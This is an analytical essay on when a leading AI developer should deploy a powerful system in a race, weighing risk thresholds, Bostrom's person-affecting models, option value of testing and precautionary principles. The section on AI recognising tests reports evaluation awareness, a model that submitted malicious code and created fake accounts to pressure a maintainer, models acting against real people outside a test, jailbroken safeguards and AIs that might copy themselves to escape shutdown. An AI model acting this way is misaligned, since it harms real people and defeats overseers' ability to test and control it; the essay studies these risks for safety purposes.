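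Followers move faster partly because they can copy the leader. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms, so they would then have less to copy. A developer that keeps its strongest system private while testing it may therefore have more time than the estimated lag suggests. It could also have much less, since the group thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out thieves working for a state.

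To estimate h, the chance that a rival deploys an equally capable system first, a developer would need to know how willing the rival is to deploy such a system as well as when it will have one. That willingness may depend on what the developer does. Anthropic and Zhipu AI, for example, made very different decisions about who could use comparable systems. Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and trusted defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 openly, and simple techniques got past its safeguards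 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

The measured lags hint that the hazard of catching up starts low and climbs. The five major open-weight releases for which Raschka gives a figure were between 64 and 175 days behind at launch, with an average of 107. If the hazard were constant, with that average lag, about two in five should have been less than 60 days behind, and none were. But five selected releases are thin evidence, and Ergo was not the first open-weight model to reach its level.

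The shape of the hazard affects when the developer should act. In the worked example, with R at 50 percent and a at 15 percent a month, suppose the developer believes its lead is a year. If it treats that year as the average under a constant hazard, h is about 8 percent a month, and it should act after 5.4 months at a risk of 18 percent. If it treats the year as a firm date, it should wait almost the whole twelve months and act at a risk just under 7 percent. With a lead of four months, it should act after about seven weeks at a risk of 31 percent under a constant hazard, or just before the four months are up at a risk of 22 percent if the date is firm.

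## How the bar depends on whose lives count

In the formulas so far, the developer's only aim is to maximise the chance that the world escapes catastrophe. The formulas leave out people who die of ordinary causes while testing goes on, and their results don't depend on how many people might live in the future.

On the impersonal view, the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice count too, so extinction is bad mainly because it prevents a vast number of future lives. On the person-affecting view, the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. Extinction is bad because it kills those people, most of whom would otherwise die within several decades. Nick Bostrom has worked through both views, in papers published 23 years apart, and the two views lead to very different advice about how fast to proceed.

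### Counting future generations

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an estimate that seems to favor hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, starting ten million years late loses 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. Bostrom himself writes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating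 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

If lost time were the only harm from delay, this exchange rate would make the acceptable risk at launch extremely low. Suppose a system's risk starts at 50 percent and each year of work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent. Another year of work would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about one in a hundred million, which would take roughly 170 years.

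When there is a rival, waiting also puts the future itself at risk. Safety work raises the chance of getting that future and delay lowers it, so the size of the future multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The bar is therefore given by the earlier formula, hR / (a + h). In the worked example it is 12.5 percent whether the future holds ten billion lives or ten billion trillion. Concern for future generations is a strong reason not to trade safety for speed, but it doesn't change the bar here because both acting and waiting carry existential risk.

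Like Binder, Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while waiting. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the risk is relatively low. With Binder's figures, a year of work on a system with a 10 percent risk removes about one percentage point of that risk, while the background danger adds about a tenth of a point.

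That comparison assumes everyone delays. A developer that waits alone gains a year of work on its own system while its rivals continue their own, so most of the danger it faces while waiting also comes from AI. In the worked example, that danger is up to 2.5 percentage points a month, instead of 0.1 percentage points a year. A high estimate of AI risk is therefore a much better argument for an agreed delay than for a delay by one company.

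### Counting only existing people

Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view gives more weight to speed, because existing people have to live long enough to benefit. This view mostly leaves out future generations because any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Under a different choice, almost none of the people in the far future would have existed, so the choice makes them neither better nor worse off.

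His 2026 paper turns this into numbers. In the simplest version, which he calls a go/no-go model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

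(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Like the act-or-never threshold, the 97 percent figure comes only from a comparison with never launching. It also assumes that a very long life is worth exactly 35 times an ordinary one, and doesn't account for who gets the extra years. Bostrom lists these gaps and adds models to fill some of them. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

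Once waiting is possible, the acceptable risk falls sharply. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m1 the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent), and a the rate of safety progress, here per year. Launching is best once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + a)

If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, this bar is about 19 percent. At that level, the gains and losses from waiting another year are equal. Another year of work cuts the risk by about two percentage points, which adds 27 or 28 expected years of life per person, and people also live through the year itself. But 2.5 percent of them die before the launch and lose their chance of a long life, an average loss of about 28 or 29 years per person. A system that starts at 50 percent risk reaches the bar after 9.4 years, and one that starts at 20 percent does so after eight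 months.

Apart from the small term m1, this is Binder's formula with ordinary death instead of extinction as the background hazard. The bar is much higher than Binder's 1 percent because the hazard is 25 times as large. On the person-affecting view, everyone now alive is in the same position as the self-interested government in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

The result depends heavily on how fast safety improves. At 1 percent a year the bar is about 69 percent, and at 90 percent a year it is about 1 percent. The result depends much less on the assumed lifespan of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary. In the timing model, a lifespan of a million years would raise the bar only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent and shorten the wait by about three months when the risk starts at 50 percent, although one reader argued that it would make immediate launch best in all but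 extreme cases. The effect is small because a longer lifespan raises both the loss from waiting and the loss from a bad launch.

### Patience, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three cumulative adjustments. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, they change the answer as follows.

| What the model includes | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
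| Years of life only | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Also 3 percent yearly discounting | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Also life twice as good after launch | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice what people already have, so they should be more careful. Discounting has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where it cuts the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

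If life after a successful launch is also better, waiting means going without that improvement, so the bar rises. With 3 percent discounting and the same safety progress, it can't go above about 34 percent, however good life becomes. When the improvement is large enough, discounting itself becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people mind waiting for a better life.

The last adjustment reflects that most people would value ten more years less if they already expected to live for centuries. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. His model values a discounted, quality-adjusted lifespan x in proportion to x raised to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. Health economists estimate that γ is between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26. With that value, a person would accept up to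 a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their lifespan, which suggests that 0.26 may understate how cautious people are about gambles this large.

The tolerable risk can change a great deal with γ. In the go/no-go comparison of 40 years with 1,400, a γ of 0.26 lowers it only from 97 to 93 percent, but a γ of 0.5 lowers it to 83 percent and a γ of 0.9 to 30 percent.

The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises. Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long it should run depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already rich gain little from getting richer, so growth alone is a poor reason to risk everyone's life. If the AI also reduces mortality, the planner should tolerate a much higher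 total risk. Earlier work by Hall and Jones suggests this is because the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, while the value of extra years of life stays high.

Individuals differ widely from these averages. Under the basic timing formula, if the risk starts at 50 percent, someone with ten years left to live should wait only about four months, until it falls to about 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years, until it falls to 13 percent. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain, so the best launch date moves earlier if policymakers give extra weight to the interests of the worse-off, as prioritarians recommend. Although poor countries have younger populations, Bostrom notes that their people have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

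This would reverse if, as one view holds, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Old people would then need superintelligence less, and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their time, but we can infer little from it about how much anyone would value a thousandth year.

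Medical progress without superintelligence could change the answer more than any of these adjustments. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident such progress would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years to launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

### What carries over to stopping a rival

Bostrom's models are about launching superintelligence in general, and most of the benefit in them comes from medicine. A decisive intervention is meant to stop other developers and might not cure anyone. His risk figure also covers only human extinction, whereas q includes a permanent loss of control in which people survive.

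The simplest way to combine the two problems is to assume that a good outcome brings long lives whoever achieves it. This extension is not Bostrom's. Let m be the ordinary death rate per month, about 0.2 percent, and ignore the small value of the months people live through while waiting. The break-even risk for people now alive is then

q* = (m + hR) / (a + m + h)

In the worked example, the bar is 13.4 percent instead of 12.5, so the developer should act about two weeks sooner. When a rival is close, ordinary deaths hardly affect the timing, and people with very different views about future generations can agree on nearly the same bar.

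The gap between the impersonal and person-affecting bars is much wider when both the race and the safety work are slow. If the rival's chance of deploying is 0.5 percent a month and safety progress is 1 percent a month, the impersonal bar is 17 percent and the person-affecting bar is 27 percent. With no rival at all, the impersonal bar drops to almost zero, while the person-affecting bar is still about 17 percent.

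The two views can also disagree about which interventions are worthwhile. Suppose a rival is about to launch a system with a 50 percent risk, and the developer could safely block all superintelligence forever. Under the go/no-go assumptions, each living person can expect 700 years of life if the rival launches and 40 if the block goes ahead. Someone who counts only existing people, and doesn't discount, should therefore let the rival launch. On the impersonal view, losing half of all expected future value would be far worse than the block, unless the block permanently ruined humanity's prospects. With 3 percent discounting, even the person-affecting view favours the block, because the 50 percent risk exceeds the 44 percent limit.

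A temporary block is easier to defend on both views. If it eventually led to a perfectly safe launch, people now alive would do better under a block of up to about 29 years than under the rival's immediate launch. So an intervention that delays launch by a decade to allow for safety research could make sense even to someone who doesn't care about future generations.

Bostrom discusses competition mainly when he compares ways of pausing. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor might also agree to stop. But a 9.4-year wait would be far too long for a developer with a lead of only months.

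### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says he is setting the impersonal view aside for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of the assumptions, while readers come away in favour of speed. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. He also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent.

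When commenters on the forum LessWrong raised similar complaints about the paper, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" where several theories share influence, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. Readers therefore shouldn't take a bar of 19 percent as his overall recommendation.

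Critics also argue that, even if future people have no moral weight of their own, existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. That reply doesn't cover concern for people who aren't born yet. Häggström says he cares about future generations and that the analysis has no place for that preference. Bostrom agreed that a wish for the world to continue would matter, but said it belonged in the study of existential risk that he had put off.

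People disagree about how strong that wish is. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries as evidence of it. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today and often leave debts to later generations. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest terms. But as Habryka argued, caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life.

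Even moderate concern for the future makes the wait much longer. One commenter on Bostrom's paper rebuilt the basic model and asked how long people would wait if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. By the timing formula, this would cut the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, both far longer than anyone lives today.

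Habryka also argued that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on tiny chances of immortality. This objection applies to the go/no-go model, under which any scheme with more than about a 3 percent chance of success would pass if the only alternative were doing nothing forever. It applies less to the timing model, under which waiting is better when the odds are expected to improve.

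Death may not be the worst outcome. Several commenters feared that an AI obedient to a few powerful people could trap everyone else in lasting servitude. In the models, a failed launch counts as zero further years of life. If failure were instead as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the go/no-go limit would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

The 97 percent figure drew the sharpest criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter noticed that the go/no-go model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain killing of 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing appalling, but anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

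Bostrom replied that he had never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable, only to show that life expectancy rises at any risk below it. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to proceed, and that a lottery with equal chances for everyone still leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The commenter answered that the problem remains in the later models at lower risks. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the basic timing model still supports launching at a risk of 32 percent, although a few more decades of work would bring the risk close to zero.

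## What waiting can teach and which mistakes can be undone

In the timing models so far, each month of work makes the AI safer. A developer can also spend a month finding out how safe the AI already is, without changing it. This information helps only if some possible result would change what the developer does, whereas making the AI safer helps even if the developer has firmly decided to launch.

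In practice, testing can reduce risk as well as provide information, because a team that finds a hidden flaw will try to fix it. But the information is useful only if the developer can still act on it, and a rival can take that ability away.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when people should develop natural land that could not be restored later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. If waiting will bring information, an irreversible step should require a stronger case than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

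Suppose logging a forest would earn 60, and the standing forest will turn out to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The owner will learn which within a year. The standing forest is worth 50 on average, so an owner who had to decide now would log it and earn 60. An owner who can wait will keep the forest if it is worth 100 and log it if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. The extra 20 is option value, the value of keeping the choice open until the owner knows more. If waiting costs nothing, logging at once makes sense only if it earns at least 100, twice the forest's average value.

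Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. They treated the freedom to invest later as an asset, like a financial option, that a company gives up when it commits. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, summarises their argument as covering irreversible commitments whose outcomes are uncertain and whose timing can be chosen. Li adds that when errors are unbounded and unrecoverable, optimising is the wrong approach altogether. The forest example doesn't support that conclusion, because the figure of 80 is an expected value and the owner's mistake was to compare logging now with never logging. Someone can therefore accept a stricter bar on these grounds without adopting a precautionary principle.

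A developer in a race may not be free to choose when to act. Suppose there is a chance h that a fire destroys the forest, timber included, during the year. Waiting is then worth 80(1 − h), so it is better than logging only if h is below 25 percent.

### When the option survives and when it expires

A developer can't undo the decision to use a misaligned AI. But if it waits and loses its lead, it may never recover it, and if the rival's AI then causes a catastrophe, that is just as permanent. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't favour waiting. The choice depends on how likely and how large each loss is. Losing the lead is the smaller loss, because the rival's launch still has a 1 − R chance of going well.

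A developer can wait a month and still have the option to act if rivals are many months behind, as in the early part of Karnofsky's story, or if they have agreed to stop and others can check that they have. Sometimes the developer can still act even after a rival catches up. If it plans to strengthen everyone's defences, for example, it might have time to do so if the rival's AI takes a while to become dangerous. The developer loses the option if the rival's system could resist the intervention, if thieves copy the developer's system, or if the plan relies on security holes that someone else closes first.

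Bostrom describes a different failure, in which launching remains possible but nobody ever does it. He compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A developer or international body with no close competitor could keep postponing the launch. More testing is an easy reason to give, because there is always another test to run. A developer can guard against this by writing down in advance which results would lead it to launch.

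### A one-month test

Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, meaning it will cause a catastrophe if the developer uses it. A one-month test catches half of all dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. R is 50 percent. If the test catches the AI, the developer cancels the launch and a rival eventually deploys.

Acting now succeeds with a probability of 80 percent. If the developer tests first and keeps its lead, there is an 80 percent chance that the AI is safe, passes and succeeds. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and the test catches it, which leaves the world depending on the rival, with even odds. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, a dangerous AI passes and causes a catastrophe. The chance of success is therefore 85 percent. If the developer loses its lead during the month, the chance is only 50 percent. With a chance h of losing the lead, testing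 is better when

0.85(1 − h) + 0.5h > 0.8

which holds for h below one in seven, or about 14 percent. At the 5 percent hazard of the earlier worked example, testing gives an 83 percent chance of success, three points more than acting at once.

If the test catches a share c of dangerous systems, it is worth taking when

h < qc(1 − R) / (R − q + qc(1 − R))

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Risk after a pass | Highest acceptable chance of losing the lead |
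|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% | 14% |
| 25% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% |

Information is worth less when the rival is more dangerous, because cancelling the launch then gains little. With R at 90 percent, the limit for the test that catches half of dangerous systems falls from 14 to 1.4 percent. If, before the rival arrived, the developer could repair half of the systems it caught, the limit would rise back to about 7 percent. For people who most fear rivals, tests are therefore valuable mainly as a guide to repairs.

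False alarms also reduce the value of testing, because the developer sometimes cancels a launch that would have gone well. If the test fails one safe system in ten, the limit at R = 50 percent falls to about 3 percent. If it fails more than one in eight, the test has no value for this decision, because even an AI that failed it would be less risky than the rival's, so the developer would launch whatever the result.

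A second month of testing is worth less than the first. After a system passes the first test, the risk is 11 percent, and a second test that catches half of the remaining dangerous systems is worth running only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 7 percent. If every dangerous system that passed the first test would also pass the second, the second test provides no new information.

### When the AI recognises the test

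It is very hard to estimate what share of dangerous systems a test would catch. A behavioural test catches a deceptive AI only if the AI misbehaves during it, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

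That figure makes good behaviour in these tests weaker evidence than it would be from a model that never suspected it was being tested. It doesn't mean that the model was sure or that it behaved differently as a result. It also doesn't mean that the model had anything to hide, since an honest model can notice the signs of a test too.

How much weaker is unclear. On the most pessimistic reading, a dangerous AI would hide successfully whenever it suspected a test. A test that would otherwise catch half of dangerous systems would then catch only 2 percent, and the limit in the worked example would fall from 14 percent to under 1 percent. On a milder reading, the AI would reveal itself in the 4 percent of cases where it suspected nothing, and fifty independent cases would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one. But the cases that raise no suspicion may be the ones that offer little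 chance to do serious harm.

It would help to know how much models change their behaviour when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

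In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test, and in this case believing the situation was artificial went with worse behaviour. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. When a model thinks it is being tested, this therefore weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure.

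Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. The explanation matters to a developer deciding when to launch, because better training would mean a lower residual risk, whereas greater awareness would mean that the test catches fewer dangerous systems.

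In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. A system capable of a decisive intervention would probably be better than today's models at recognising tests, so experience with today's models may overstate how much a month of behavioural testing could teach. Methods that read a model's internal states might partly compensate, since they can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested even when the model doesn't express it.

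### A burst of progress once the system exists

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once a working system exists, and his multiphase model represents it with illustrative rates. Before then, safety work lowers the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five, and 2 percent a year after that.

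Bostrom calculates the best pause for several starting risks. The table covers the case where the system already exists and progress in the five-year phase is 5 percent a year. The risks at launch follow from his rates.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
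| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

The pauses end exactly when progress slows, because another month then removes much less risk. They are long because the only harms from delay in this model are ordinary deaths and the later arrival of benefits that people would prefer sooner. If the rival from the earlier worked example is added, with a hazard of 5 percent a month and R at 50 percent, a developer whose system starts at a 40 percent risk should act after 3.6 months, at a risk of about 28 percent, instead of waiting 1.3 years.

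Bostrom's model also lets decision-makers shorten the period before the system exists. If that period would normally last five years and the risk today is 50 percent, the model's best plan is to skip it and spend 1.3 years working on the finished system. If the risk is 80 percent, it is better to use the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years. His general advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then take time before fully deploying it.

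That advice is riskier in a race than in his model, because a developer that rushes to build the system may make its rivals hurry too. The model also leaves out the chance that the system escapes or is stolen during the pause.

### A policy in place of a date

Unlike the multiphase model, Bostrom's testing model doesn't assume that the developer knows the starting risk. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing the test equals its true risk at that moment.

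After each test result, the developer gives more weight to the risk levels that made the result likely. With no earlier phase, the first test comes after about 2.2 months, when safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

The solution is a policy, a rule for whether to launch or keep working given the time and the test results so far. In the scenario from the table, a developer following this policy waits an average of 1.4 years to launch a system whose true initial risk is 1 percent, and 8.9 years to launch one whose true initial risk is 99 percent. A developer with a fixed launch date would launch both at the same time.

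Compared with launching at the best fixed date, testing in this scenario delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in the five-year phase is 10 percent a year instead of 5, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The developer still does better by the model's standard, because the time saved outweighs the added risk.

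The gains are small, between 0.06 and 3.6 percent of expected value across eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and too insensitive to reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, though they can detect a terrible system.

In another way, his tests detect danger too well. A system with a 99 percent risk fails them almost every time. If the danger comes from an AI that hides its goals until it can succeed, the most dangerous system might pass as reliably as the safest. The model also leaves out rivals, who could cut the testing short. And as Bostrom stresses, testing has value only if the people in charge are willing and able to base their decision on the results.

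### Starting with steps that can be undone

A developer can also learn by using the AI in a limited way. The developer could start with tasks whose results people can check and reverse, such as finding security holes for human engineers to patch, and let the AI do more as evidence builds up. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a modest step of this kind.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a similar choice for companies adopting AI, which can deploy fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Greater uncertainty about future technology makes both waiting and the pilot more attractive, because the company can act on good news and walk away from bad news. The value of full deployment doesn't change with uncertainty, as long as the average forecast stays the same. A pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

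Tewari leaves out competition, which can strengthen the case for a pilot. In the worked example, suppose the chance of losing the lead is 20 percent. Suppose also that the developer learns as much from a limited first step as from a month of laboratory testing, and that the step halves the chance of losing the lead, perhaps by persuading some rivals to hold back. The chance of success is then 81.5 percent with the limited first step, 80 percent with acting fully at once, and 78 percent with laboratory testing.

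The first step can be worth taking even if it carries some danger. Suppose dangerous systems that would exploit their limited access are as easy to catch as other dangerous systems. Then taking the first step is better than acting fully at once as long as fewer than about 27 percent of dangerous systems would use that access to cause a catastrophe. The limit is this high because in most of those cases the later launch or the rival would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

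A series of small steps can still close off the later choice. Tewari cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warn that a real option needs a credible right to choose later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A staged intervention could lack any of these.

The harm from a mistake may not be limited. AISI (2026) found that models in its July evaluation, which had internet access, had acted against real people outside the test exercise. Nobody suffered real-world harm. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluation work around the start of October. A developer with a 5 percent monthly chance of losing its lead would have about a 10 percent chance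 of losing it during a similar two-month pause. A more capable AI might use the same kind of access to copy itself elsewhere, and its makers might then be unable to shut it down.

The developer may also find it hard to stop. If hospitals and power companies rely on the AI's protection, withdrawing it leaves them exposed. Rivals that notice the first step may speed up or hide their work, which would force the developer to choose between continuing with too little evidence and giving up its lead.

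Even a perfect record on small tasks may be weak evidence of how an AI will handle the large one. Early steps can expose carelessness and ordinary faults, but are poor at exposing an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Some interventions, such as disabling every competing project at once, can't be done in stages.

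## The precautionary case for a stricter bar

All the reasons for waiting so far, including option value, fit within expected-value reasoning because the developer waits to improve the average outcome. Defenders of precaution think some harms call for extra caution even after a decision-maker has accounted for everything that affects the expected value. Their argument has three premises when applied to a decisive intervention.

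1. If the developer's AI is misaligned, the harm will be total and permanent.
2. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is.
3. Waiting is not comparably bad.
4. Therefore the developer should insist on a lower residual risk than expected value implies.

The first premise follows from the definition of catastrophe, and the second is plausible because a deceptive AI may pass any tests used to estimate q. The third is much harder to defend when a rival is close.

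### What precautionary principles require

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* includes two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

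A developer that wants to intervene could cite the Rio wording, which doesn't require certainty that the rival's AI is dangerous before acting to stop it. The philosopher Per Sandin points out that a precaution is always against something, and that people should state what. Waiting is a precaution against the developer's own AI, while intervening is one against the rival's.

The burden of proof is more useful to the side that wants to wait. It can be met by showing safety to some agreed standard, without certainty. Placing it on a company also gives the company a reason to look for flaws in its AI, whereas one that may launch until someone else proves danger has a reason not to look. This would partly offset the bias towards acting first that worried Karnofsky.

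The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds his "core" precautionary principle on the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, the rule would be absurd. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin selects the first even if the 5 is extremely unlikely. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

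- People have no reliable way to judge how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

A developer with no close rival might meet all four conditions. But even then, the second condition fails for anyone who accepts Bostrom's person-affecting models, because they care a great deal about the chance of a very long life. With a close rival, the second condition fails for everyone, because waiting doesn't guarantee any acceptable minimum.

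The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Many rules recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent disaster, so their agreement gives little guidance for harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* replies directly to Gardiner, using the varied habits of navigators to argue that no single rule describes what careful people do.

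In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes one principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it. For a developer in a race, the first principle can support either intervening or waiting, because waiting may also eliminate options. The second applies to both the developer's AI and its rival's.

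### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, set the strictest standard. They would forbid any action or policy that might severely harm health or the environment worldwide unless its safety is scientifically near-certain. They confine this rule to certain kinds of problems so that it doesn't stop all activity.

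Taleb and colleagues are mainly concerned with ruin, meaning the total failure of a system. They warn that risks of ruin can look small and reasonable individually but still accumulate. Someone who takes a 1 percent risk of ruin 69 times has about an even chance of being ruined.

This is a strong argument against taking such risks repeatedly. A company that accepted a 5 percent risk of catastrophe with every new generation of AI would be more likely than not to have caused one by the fourteenth. A decisive intervention is different because the developer takes the risk once, and success ends a danger that would otherwise keep growing. In the earlier worked example, the rival adds as much as 2.5 percentage points of risk a month, for a total of 35 percent over two years. Concern about accumulating risk therefore also counts against a long wait.

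NECSI's summary *Precautionary Principle* argues that even large and likely benefits cannot outweigh a small chance of ruin, because the harm from ruin is infinite. But if the harm is infinite, every option with some chance of ruin has infinite expected harm, whether that chance is 1 percent or 50 percent. To choose between such options, the developer has to compare the probabilities, which the expected-value formulas already do.

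### When both choices risk catastrophe

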